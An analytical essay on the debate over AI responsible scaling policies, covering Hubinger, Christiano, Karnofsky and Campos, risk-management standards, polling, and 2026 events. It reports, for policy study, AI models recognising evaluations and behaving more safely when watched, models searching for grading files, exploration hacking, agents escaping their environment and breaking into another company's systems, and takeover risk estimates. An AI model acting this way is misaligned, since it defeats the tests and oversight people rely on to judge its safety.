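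The same method cannot show what a model would try to do on its own. If testers train a model to copy itself to another computer and it succeeds, they learn that it can do so, but not whether it would have tried without the training. If they skip that training and the model behaves well, it may simply have recognised the test. Hubinger's plan therefore relies on capability evaluations first and leaves safety evaluations for later. A developer may train the next model if trends in the capability results indicate that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. When that is no longer clear, the developer needs evidence about the model's behaviour and should not train anything larger without it.

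People must also be able to produce the worked examples, which is easy for exam questions but much harder for long tasks that nobody has yet done well. Trial and reward is useful for those tasks, but it brings back the risk of exploration hacking. Hubinger suggested starting with weak human examples and then using rewards to look for stronger performance. Capabilities evaluations are therefore likely to be more reliable for knowledge than for the long, independent work that matters in a takeover.

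### How reliable the tests turned out to be

In November 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, strongly disagreed with Hubinger's claim that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could make capabilities evaluations reliable. He wrote that people often and unpredictably find new ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step before answering. A model connected to tools and other software may also do far more than it can on its own. Testers have privileged access to the model, but they would have to anticipate what everyone else in the world might come up with.

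Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, though he thought the problem was "not that bad". He argued that the gains from better prompting and tools generally seemed small compared with those from scaling, and that developers could test directly for abilities that would make such tools more useful, such as noticing and correcting mistakes. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques and found that most improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, which gives reason to doubt that the gains are small.

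His third reply was better. A company could keep its largest model mostly in-house, or give it only to partners whose tools it could test. This would make the evaluation more reliable because the testers would know how people would use the model. It would also cost the company most of the income from its best product, and it would fail if someone stole the weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that once a model leaks, attackers are on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. It also argues that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to draw out everything a model can do.

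Even worked examples may be less dependable than Hubinger expected. In early 2025, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* described more ordinary ways they can fail than gradient hacking. A model may do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, so training it to imitate people makes it worse. Training may also need more examples than testers have. Either problem could lead a developer to underestimate even an honest model's abilities.

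Later evidence supports Hubinger's pessimism about tests of behaviour. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that signs of models recognising a test had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained by trial and reward. Some models searched for the files used to grade them. When researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, its covert harmful behaviour increased, which suggests that awareness had been making the models look safer than they were. Hobbhahn thought evaluations had also become much weaker evidence about capabilities. Hubinger's remedy of training on the task was meant for this situation, so the finding counts most against developers who skip that step.

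### Whether one dangerous ability can stand in for the others

Hubinger thought it did not matter much which capabilities a policy tested, because he expected most dangerous abilities to rise together. A company could therefore measure the ones that policymakers found most worrying and still get warning of the rest. He added that researchers could check whether the abilities did rise together, and change course if they did not.

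A test of one ability can warn of another danger only if the two are correlated and the tested ability appears early enough. Suppose skill in hacking and biology both rise steadily with effective compute. If a model triggers the hacking test at 100 units but becomes dangerous in biology at 50, the warning comes too late, even though the two skills are perfectly correlated. A company can avoid this by testing for each danger separately, but Anthropic's first policy spelled out a test only for autonomy.

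Another difficulty, according to a commenter, is that the policy itself may weaken the correlation. Companies that want to pass a test will try to suppress the particular ability it measures. A developer might remove biology from the training data and leave the model just as good at hacking. The model would then be safer in biology, but its biology score would no longer indicate how dangerous it was elsewhere. The commenter expected that even broader attempts to suppress dangerous abilities would work best on the tested ones, since companies would use the tests to check their success.

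Collman thought it unlikely, though possible, that correlations between abilities would be too weak to cover dangers nobody had thought of. He worried more that testers might miss a method that draws out abilities of every kind. A team that had not thought of step-by-step reasoning, for example, could have underestimated all of a model's abilities, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed the mistake.

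Hubinger also acknowledged that if early warning signs arrive together, the dangerous abilities may too. He recommended testing the next model throughout its training and strictly limiting how much larger it could be than the last model that had passed. He thought this required only slight continuity in AI progress. The size limit is the more robust safeguard because it restricts how far a company can go even when its tests miss something, but it would also slow companies before any danger had appeared.

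### Practical reasons to prefer a scaling policy

Hubinger's remaining arguments were mostly political. An RSP gives a company or a government something definite to adopt, and Anthropic had already shown that adopting one was possible. The contrast with a pause is weaker than he made it sound, since the March letter specified which models to stop training and a minimum length for the pause. In the comments, Hubinger called the six-month proposal "actually actionable", but he thought it lacked an answer to what would happen after six months.

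Hubinger also wanted early wins. Citing research on American presidents, he argued that political influence grows when people use it successfully, so an incomplete RSP could make stronger rules easier to obtain. Elsewhere on the forums, he added that AI's growing economic importance would keep creating new chances to legislate. He suspected that his critics disagreed mainly because they expected AI to advance too quickly for anyone to revise the first rules. This disagreement matters because a weak first law is much less useful if there is no time for another. One commenter suggested different early wins, such as banning certain uses of AI, which would not require anyone to accept continued scaling.

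Hubinger also thought the order in which companies and governments act mattered. He wrote that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies follow a safety standard and the rest press ahead without it, because the obvious solution is to make everyone follow it. Collman replied that this was an obvious step but might not be a solution, since the standard itself could be inadequate.

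Hubinger's most persuasive political argument is that companies and governments are much more willing to give up value they might have in future than value they already have. They should therefore find it easier to accept strict conditions on models that do not exist yet than an immediate pause. The weakness is that a company reaching its threshold will have a powerful new model nearly ready to sell, and keeping the promise will then mean giving up as much as a pause would have required earlier, or more. Collman warned that impractical measures would not get easier later. An early promise helps most if a government can enforce it by the time the company has that much to lose, and Hubinger's plan included that step.

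Finally, an RSP restricts nobody if dangerous abilities never arrive. People who doubt that language models will become that capable can therefore support one while expecting few restrictions, and developers can go on publishing the weights of models below a threshold. Hubinger thought this threshold should be lower for models with public weights, because they are easier to misuse. An immediate pause would apply in full even if the sceptics were right.

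Hubinger did not think every RSP deserved support. He wanted companies to use fine-tuning in their capabilities tests, to show that they would run the tests properly (for example, by committing to an external auditor), and to leave an explicit gap for safety evaluations of takeover-capable models. Anthropic's policy, which he had helped to draft, promised fine-tuning but not an external auditor.

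### What concrete requests can hide

The most fundamental objection in the *RSPs are pauses done right* thread was to the demand for concrete, measurable conditions. A commenter who had seen similar problems in neuroscience feared that it would lead people to use whatever measurements they already had. Neuroscientists can reliably record reaction times and electrical activity in the brain, so they run many experiments relating the two and describe the results as findings about attention. The commenter wrote that many privately admit they still do not know what attention is. AI safety could go the same way, with a growing body of test results giving the public and the researchers themselves an inflated sense of how much anyone understands. The commenter would have preferred Anthropic to state prominently that its plan was a best guess and not yet reassuring.

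Hubinger replied that his proposal already separated the evaluations developers could run from those they could not, and that a good RSP would make the difference explicit. He thought it unfair to criticise him for assuming that researchers would eventually solve safety evaluations, because every story in which AI goes well depends on a solution that nobody has yet.

Another commenter answered that criticism is useful even without an alternative, because it exposes hidden assumptions. That is right, but Hubinger had stated his main assumption openly, and the complaint fits Anthropic's policy better than his post. His reply is less convincing about capabilities evaluations, because he presented the method as settled and then qualified its reliability a month later. Collman's concern applies especially to these evaluations, since under an RSP a developer that is wrongly confident that its tests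 are sufficient keeps scaling.

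## The case for scaling policies from people who would prefer a global pause

Hubinger presented RSPs as the right way to pause. Later that month, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky made a more reluctant case for them. Both thought a lasting global pause would be safer than any RSP, but neither expected the world to agree to a pause, so they backed RSPs as the best compromise available. Their case holds only if good RSPs would remove much of the risk and people who reject an immediate pause would accept one that starts only under stated conditions.

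### Christiano's preferred pause

Christiano thought AI developers did not understand superhuman systems well enough to deploy them without considerable risk, and lacked the security and internal controls even to train them safely. If those protections did not improve, he wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, the only question would be when to pause. He thought the safest choice in an ideal world would be to stop immediately. But because the current risk was low enough, he thought a company or country could justify continuing if it had a good plan for noticing and responding to a rise in risk.

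He preferred a global, long-lasting and effectively enforced pause that would also stop the production of some kinds of computing hardware. He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in Western countries alone, because chip factories would keep working and developers could catch up quickly afterwards. AI work could also move to countries with looser rules in the meantime. He thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be requiring better protections before anyone trained a larger model, or limiting how fast effective compute could grow. Such rules would often cause temporary pauses.

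### His assessment of Anthropic's policy

Christiano called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction but a long way short of an ideal RSP. He also named a related weakness for most of the strengths he listed.

| Subject | What he valued | What he wanted improved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Specific results that would move Anthropic to ASL-3 | The tests were extremely rough and needed a clearer relationship to risk |
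| Security | A concrete statement of which thieves the company aimed to stop | Audits and attack exercises that would let outsiders trust the security, which nobody had yet worked out |
| Oversight | The board had to approve ASL-4 definitions and tests, and Anthropic had to publish them, before scaling past ASL-3 | Effective independent oversight of changes to the policy |
| ASL-4 | Early guidance on what would trigger it and what protections it would need | More detail, or a clear process for deciding whether protections were adequate |

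Christiano put the chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", though nobody had data from which to calculate this figure. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method agreed with a figure above 90%, but stressed that it depended on details such as the low pass mark for each task and preparing the model on similar tasks first. A single round of the five-task test can still miss a model that succeeds only one time in ten, but this does not refute Christiano, because Anthropic would repeat the test and the tasks are much easier than causing a catastrophe.

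Even so, he told a commenter that there was a small but non-negligible risk before ASL-3, and that he would vote for a lower threshold or for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that February. He accepted Anthropic's threshold because neither he nor the company was the median decision-maker.

The same commenter asked about dangers that nobody had thought of, which a list of tests cannot cover. Christiano thought the concern was valid but would not persuade governments or companies to take significant action without further argument. He thought specific promises were better than a vague assurance of safety because critics could say where the promises fell short.

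### What the tenfold estimate measures

Christiano's most optimistic claim was that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected stronger signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers to manage the danger or pause.

He acknowledged that risk would remain under these policies. He thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible", and suggested that the policies might need another name. He added that a more pessimistic person might put the risk of global catastrophe above 10% even if every developer had a very good RSP.

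The tenfold figure combines two probabilities. Let *w* be the chance that clear warning signs appear in time, and *r* the chance that companies and governments then respond well enough to prevent the catastrophe. The policy prevents a catastrophe only if both happen, so the share of the original risk that remains is 1 − *w* × *r*. When a commenter challenged the figure, Christiano explained that it reflected the chance of getting strong evidence in time, assuming very good implementation. In effect, he set *w* at 90% and *r* close to 100%. The result changes quickly if the response is less reliable:

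| Chance of a warning in time | Chance that the response works | Risk remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 10% | tenfold |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | about fivefold |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | less than twofold |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | about 1.2 times |

Christiano said he worried mainly about implementation and that almost all the risk came from people failing to manage dangers that had already appeared. The tenfold figure leaves out this worry, so it describes only what an RSP could achieve under favourable conditions.

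The commenter doubted that even good implementation would be enough, arguing that the outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and that a pause of a few years would make little difference. Christiano replied that a very good RSP would require a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely hard. He also expected far more research once safety concerns had stopped a $10 trillion industry, with perhaps a thousandfold gap between low and high effort. If researchers still failed but understood the danger well, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years. The commenter's estimate of the risk reduction rose only from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25, which leaves 80% of the risk.

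Their disagreement was partly about what counts as a very good RSP. Christiano was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part. He thought this needed significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium, though he conceded that this was debatable. This weakens the argument from compromise. An RSP was available in October 2023 because one company could adopt it alone, but the tenfold figure applies to a worldwide regime that, like a global pause, was not available. For Anthropic's actual policy, he claimed only a meaningful reduction in risk, by making protective work more urgent and a pause more likely.

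The estimate also covers only some of the dangers. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had earlier put a 15% probability on humanity going badly wrong in other ways during a period of rapid technological change, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano agreed that an RSP would not address those risks and thought very few AI policies would.

Christiano gave no calculation for the tenfold figure. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he described a newer set of risk estimates as statements of subjective belief with no precise model behind them, and the 2023 figure is best read the same way. The most useful part of the 2023 estimate is the claim that warnings will probably come first, but even that has become less certain. In a November 2026 lecture, reported in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano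 said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

### Karnofsky's pause and its partial versions

Karnofsky estimated the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10% and 90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. Even 10% was enough for his argument. He also thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for adequate protections. Better security could take years to build, and alignment needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

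If everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on three kinds of work: making general AI more capable than the current best systems, building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and developing algorithms that could contribute significantly to scaling or general capability. He thought researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models. He also found it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale, or better techniques applied to a finished model, would make AI catastrophically dangerous.

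Karnofsky's pause would end once it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would start again before anyone went further. Development might therefore alternate between small steps and long stops for decades. An RSP also allows scaling up to a limit, but Karnofsky's pause would begin immediately and require developers to show that the next step was safe before taking it.

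Karnofsky feared that campaigning for this pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave out algorithms, hardware and improvements to finished models. Rules with loopholes might bind only honest developers, so the most careful people would drop out and the least careful would race ahead. Governments might also regulate the wrong thing, for example by restricting the release of models but not their training.

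Karnofsky worried that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a ban, so developers could scale up quickly once it ended. If those improvements allowed effective compute to grow fourfold each year, a developer could increase it by 4³, or 64 times, as soon as a three-year ban on larger models ended. Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase, so it might pass through three testing intervals in one training run instead of over three years. Work on protections during the ban would help, but developers would get the warnings about what to protect against close together. He added that people might also lift a ban because they thought its supporters had "cried wolf".

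One of Christiano's commenters disputed the premise, arguing that AI companies' scaling attracts investment in chips, so stopping it would slow hardware progress too. The rebound would then be smaller, but it would probably not disappear, because companies would still want chips to run the models they already had.

Karnofsky judged two imaginary partial pauses:

- **Probably good:** The United States passes a law against training runs above the computing power of the current best models, intending to keep it until science can convincingly limit the risks. The public broadly supports it. He would welcome the law even with weak enforcement at first, no international agreement, and no limits on hardware or algorithms.
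- **Bad:** A president imposes a scaling pause by executive orders that the next administration is likely to overturn. Enforcement is patchy, and hardware and algorithms continue to improve.

Neither pause covers hardware or algorithms, so that gap cannot explain why Karnofsky judged them differently. The law would last longer, and he hoped it would show other countries how serious the danger was and lead to better enforcement and protections. A short pause would leave the rebound without these benefits. Karnofsky had very low confidence in his favourable verdict on the law and was also unsure of his verdict on the short pause, but together they show that he objected to pauses likely to collapse and did not require a pause to be complete from the start.

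### Agreement on when to stop

Karnofsky's main argument for RSPs was that they could build a coalition. Some people thought the dangers were distant or ridiculous. Others took them seriously but expected safety work to keep up, partly because better models would help with the research. Still others thought the risk was real but small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Few of them would support an immediate pause, but he thought all of them should be able to support an RSP.

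He thought it extremely valuable to establish that some conditions would justify stopping. Agreeing on one set of conditions would not rule out others, and people could revise the list later. He also thought good regulation was very hard to design, so he wanted companies to make a first attempt and learn from its failures.

A critic replied that this was a compromise with only one side, because everyone on Karnofsky's list was more optimistic than he was. Karnofsky agreed, but thought compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress, given the state of politics.

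Such a coalition can form easily because its members expect different things to happen, but it comes under strain once a test finds a dangerous ability. Sceptics may doubt the test. People who expected safety research to keep up may argue that researchers need the next model. Those most concerned about rival countries have the strongest reason to change their minds, because they may not want a rival to be the first to have an ability dangerous enough to justify a pause.

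Events in 2026 partly tested the idea. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that it might be necessary to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). This is close to the consensus Karnofsky wanted, since the signatories agreed to prepare for a slowdown without having to agree that it should start.

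The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). It had not agreed to any stopping conditions beforehand, so it did not break a promise. But its reason for refusing is also why the third group is the weakest part of Karnofsky's coalition. By 2026 Karnofsky thought unilateral commitments to stop were a mistake, so his argument depends more on agreement among governments and rival companies.

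Christiano's position had changed as well. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in November 2026, by then a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He also wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, until their security improved, because thieves could steal the improvements. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he expected the security work to take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people shared his view. This partial pause follows from his 2023 reasoning that carrying on was defensible only while the risk was low and the plan for handling it was good enough.

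### Whether the public would have supported a pause

One commenter on Karnofsky's post thought he had underestimated the public, writing that recent surveys suggested quite a bit of support for a strongly enforced global pause, even if people in the industry considered it extreme. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development. Two years later, 67% of American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

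In September 2026, 64% of American adults and 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A CBS News poll that month found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. This supports Karnofsky's view that more people will accept conditions than a prohibition.

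The standards in that question were compulsory, however, and voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is also a conditional pause, but a much stricter one than Anthropic's 2023 policy, which allows development to continue until a warning sign appears. The 82% figure probably overstates support, since the question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement and did not offer a competing policy. The institute also drew its sample from opt-in online panels.

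None of this shows that the public would support the pause that Christiano and Karnofsky preferred, which included hardware. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, and that voters would reject the job losses and the fall in the stock market. But Karnofsky also thought a narrower American law would probably be good if it had broad public support, and the polls suggest that it could get that support.

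The government was the harder obstacle. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Donald Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage. But slightly fewer than half of Americans rated competition with China as highly important, while about eight in ten gave that rating to keeping AI under human control.

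A commenter urged Christiano not to underestimate his ability to change politicians' views and settle for a compromise too soon. Karnofsky partly agreed. He had not decided whether he should campaign for any particular policy, but he thought somebody should be trying to win a pause, and he did not want his silence to look like opposition.

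## The case that scaling policies fall short of standard risk management

A tenfold cut in risk, which Christiano thought a very good RSP might achieve, could still leave more risk than the public would accept. Anthropic's first policy did not specify an acceptable level of risk. Simeon Campos made this omission central to *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted on 25 October 2023. He argued that other dangerous industries already had a better method of managing risk than the one AI developers were inventing.

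Campos agreed with two of the principles behind RSPs, that companies should state safety requirements they must meet to continue and that they should test their models rigorously. But he wanted developers to estimate the risks first and then use the tests to check those estimates.

### The standard sequence

According to Campos, the purpose of risk management is to show that risks are below an acceptable level, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody understands a system well enough to rule out a disaster, the developer has not met that burden, even if nobody can prove that the system is dangerous. Engineers can show that the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant is low because they know how reactors work and fail. Campos thought nobody could do this for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

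Campos expected the objection that AI had not yet caused a catastrophe. He answered that smaller failures are a warning. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and no company could reliably stop people from using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Campos quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Seals on earlier flights had eroded in ways the designers did not expect, and Feynman thought the safe return of those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe.

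Most industries manage risk in roughly the same six steps:

1. **Set a risk tolerance.** The organisation decides how likely and how severe a harm it is willing to accept. The scale can be rough, with each category covering a factor of ten or more.
2. **Identify the risks.** It lists everything that could go wrong, using systematic methods to find what it might otherwise miss.
3. **Assess them.** It estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and compares them with the tolerance.
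4. **Treat them.** It changes the project until the risks fall within the tolerance. An AI developer could narrow what a system is for, supervise it more closely, or take away its internet access.
5. **Monitor them.** It checks that the estimates still hold while the project runs. Campos thought capabilities evaluations were most useful here.
6. **Report them.** It tells the people concerned, especially those who bear the risk, what it found and did.

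Organisations are meant to set their risk tolerance before measuring the risk, because otherwise they could set it just above the result. When the tolerance is fixed in advance, people can also see what danger someone else's project exposes them to.

### How the five components compare with ISO 31000

Campos compared ARC Evals' five components with ISO 31000, a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

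| ARC Evals' component | Closest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria stating the amount and type of risk the organisation may take | A scale of likelihood, without which nobody can argue that a model that passes the tests is safe |
| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of each risk, then comparison with the criteria | Any analysis of how large the risks are, and a systematic way of finding them |
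| Response | A plan for treating each risk | An acceptable level that the protections have to reach |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before the danger arises, since Anthropic promised results only after deployment |

The third row is the most serious. Anthropic's security standard for ASL-3 models aimed to make theft expensive for states, a weaker goal than preventing it. Campos thought there was a significant chance that Russia or China would steal such a model, and said he knew of no supporter of RSPs who denied it. Without a risk tolerance, nobody could say whether that chance was too high.

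ISO's *Risk management* (2018) is less demanding than the comparison suggests. An organisation may analyse its risks in words instead of numbers, and may amend its risk criteria as it goes. ISO also acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, particularly when the consequences are severe. If no treatment reduces a risk enough, the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review. ISO lists stopping the activity as one option, alongside accepting the risk or increasing it to pursue an opportunity.

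A developer could therefore follow ISO 31000, set a very high risk tolerance, and never have to stop. An RSP is stricter on this point because it commits the developer to pause if its protections are inadequate. Campos conceded that most European standards officials considered the ISO guides weak, and that risk specialists in industries such as medical devices considered them extremely weak. His case is stronger when he compares RSPs with nuclear regulators' practices.

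### Thresholds without likelihoods

Campos's first main complaint was that RSPs set limits on what a model can do without giving the probability of harm. He quoted Anthropic's argument that an ASL-3 model would not pose a threat of escaping and replicating, since it was unlikely either to defeat basic security or to survive by itself afterwards. Campos thought it mattered enormously whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found the first two alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show that the chance was below 1 in 1,000.

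A model would have to both break out and survive to spread, which helps Anthropic's case, but how much it helps depends on probabilities that Anthropic did not give. If each chance is 1 in 10 and the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100. If each is 1 in 1,000, the chance of both is one in a million. But the two are probably related, since a model skilled enough to break out is more likely to be skilled enough to survive. In the worst case, a model that can do one can always do the other, and if each chance is 1 in 10, the chance of both is also 1 in 10.

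Vague words also make it hard to hold a company to account after an accident. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky. If the company had instead put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and a critic had put it at 1 in 10, the accident would be strong evidence that the company was wrong, because it was 100 times more likely under the critic's estimate.

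Capability thresholds have a similar gap. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at which a model could help most people with any life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the threshold should be most graduates, and whether it would be acceptable if the model could help only 10% of them do so. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two million such graduates and 20,000 specialists. A model that could help 10% of the graduates would add 200,000 capable people, ten times the number of specialists, and still be below the threshold.

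Campos suggested that developers state their risk tolerance in terms such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so a developer at that limit would be accepting at least 80,000 expected deaths. Many people would find this outrageous, but they could only object to the figure once the developer had published it, which is a strong argument for publishing one.

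In later comments on LessWrong, Campos distinguished more clearly between key risk indicators and risk tolerance, which he thought the AI safety community had confused. A key risk indicator is a measurement that stands in for a risk, such as a test score. A risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is willing to take, which doesn't depend on any test result. Once developers treat evaluations as one kind of indicator, they can add others. Campos's example was a rule based on how many bioterrorists get past a model's safeguards in a year.

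A fixed risk tolerance would also make it harder for a company to change its tests when it dislikes the results. METR (2024) thought a developer whose model triggers an early test should often pause and build a better test before adopting expensive protections. It conceded that developers might be under intense pressure to design the new test to produce the result they want, which would undermine the accountability the promise was meant to create. A company with a stated tolerance would still have to argue that the new test shows the risk is acceptable. It could manipulate that argument too, but outsiders would know what it had to prove.

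### An incomplete list of dangers

Campos's second main complaint was that nothing in an RSP ensures that the developer has thought of every important danger. A developer that tests only for the dangers on its list learns nothing about the others. Campos found nuclear accidents remarkable for how unexpected they were. Engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible, and at Fukushima everything failed at once.

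He argued that one danger RSPs did not seem to cover was the interaction of several abilities. A model might pass separate tests of hacking and persuasion because it is too poor at hacking to break into a company and too poor at persuasion to run a large fraud. It might still persuade an employee to reveal a password and then do the modest hacking that remains. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted finer distinctions, with separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse.

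The nuclear industry's record shows how hard it is to list every risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two omissions. The first full American study of reactor risk, completed in 1975, covered fire only superficially, although the Browns Ferry plant had a serious fire that year. Analysts then built detailed fire models, but they largely overlooked accidents during shutdown until a French study in 1990 found that, under some conditions, these could be about as frequent as accidents at full power.

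The NRC now tells plant owners that it is difficult, if not impossible, to determine the size of the risks an analysis leaves out. It also says that nobody can yet explicitly calculate how a plant's organisation and management affect its risk. AI companies face the same limitation, because a rushed release or a careless employee could defeat a good security plan.

So Campos could not reasonably demand a complete list, but he could demand a process that keeps finding omissions, as the nuclear industry has. The NRC analyses accidents that nearly happened at American plants, ranks them by how close they came to damaging the reactor core, and reports on them every year. Anthropic's first policy had no equivalent. It promised an investigation if a model overshot a threshold, but that would reveal only dangers that Anthropic already had a test for.

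If dangerous abilities rise together, as Hubinger expects, a test for one would give warning of others. This is a partial answer because it covers only dangers that come from a model's abilities, not a weakness in the company's security or a new kind of attacker.

### What nuclear regulators do with their estimates

The nuclear comparison is a reply to the objection that nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Reactor engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. Campos quoted an account of that period in which plants failed too rarely for anyone to calculate a failure rate, so scientists, companies and the public could all believe what they liked. Engineers then turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of smaller failures and estimates the chance of each.

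The usual measure is core damage frequency, the chance per reactor per year of an accident that severely damages the fuel. Campos's figures are mostly close to the regulator's, but he made the record look somewhat better than it is and the rule look firmer than it is.

| Chance of core damage per reactor per year | Figure Campos quoted | Regulator's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Level the regulator looks for | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000, as a guideline |
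| Plants in operation | About 1 in 1 million for the best | 1 in 250,000 for the best, 1 in 20,000 for the median, 1 in 10,000 for the worst |
| New designs | Almost 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million |
| Accidents worldwide so far | None | 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 |

The difference for the best operating plants may come from which hazards analysts included. Siu and colleagues used estimates for 61 American reactors that cover fires, floods and earthquakes, which they warn can add significantly to the total.

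The NRC treats the figure of 1 in 10,000 less strictly than the passage Campos quoted, in which reactor designs "must meet" it. When an owner wants to make a change that slightly raises a plant's risk, the regulator may ask for evidence that the total risk is below that level. It calls its numerical boundaries indicative and says it deliberately left them blurry so that it can use its judgement. It also considers safety margins, back-up systems and compliance with other rules. Its staff have called the figure a subsidiary goal and discussed whether to make it a fundamental one.

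Under the NRC's fundamental goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The NRC applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Core damage frequency is a substitute that is easier to calculate, and in this respect it resembles a capability threshold. But the NRC has publicly stated which harm the substitute represents and how much of that harm is acceptable, which Anthropic had not done for its thresholds.

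In the last row of the table, six serious accidents in about 15,400 reactor-years give a rate of roughly one per 2,600 reactor-years, about eight times the median calculated estimate for American plants. Critics of the industry emphasized this gap after Fukushima in 2011. Siu and colleagues replied that the historical rate treats all reactors as identical and ignores decades of improvements. But they accept that the calculated figures can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, partly because the usual error ranges leave out accidents nobody has analysed.

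AI developers would have a harder time estimating risk than reactor engineers. Reactor analysts can observe how often pumps and valves fail and build their estimates from those rates, but nobody has comparable records of stolen AI models or of attacks made with them. Nuclear history does offer Campos some support, because the first reactor studies relied on experts' guesses for how often accident-starting events such as equipment failures occur, and engineers corrected those guesses as evidence came in. Siu and colleagues report that the later data gave lower figures, so the experts had erred on the side of caution.

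### A worked estimate

This example uses invented numbers to show how such an estimate works. Suppose a developer wants to know the chance that theft of its ASL-3 model will lead to an attack that kills at least 100,000 people. Its experts estimate a 10% chance each year that someone steals the model, a 5% chance that the thief then attempts such an attack, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year.

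If the developer had set its tolerance at 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk would be five times too high. The developer could use the estimate to work out that cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 1% would bring the risk down to 1 in 20,000, within the tolerance. A capability threshold alone can show that a model needs better security, but not how much better.

The same example shows why defenders of RSPs doubt these numbers. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of three about each of the three chances, and if all the errors run in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

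| | Theft in a year | Thief attempts mass harm | Attempt succeeds | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate three times too high | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 1 in 54,000 |
| Estimates correct | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
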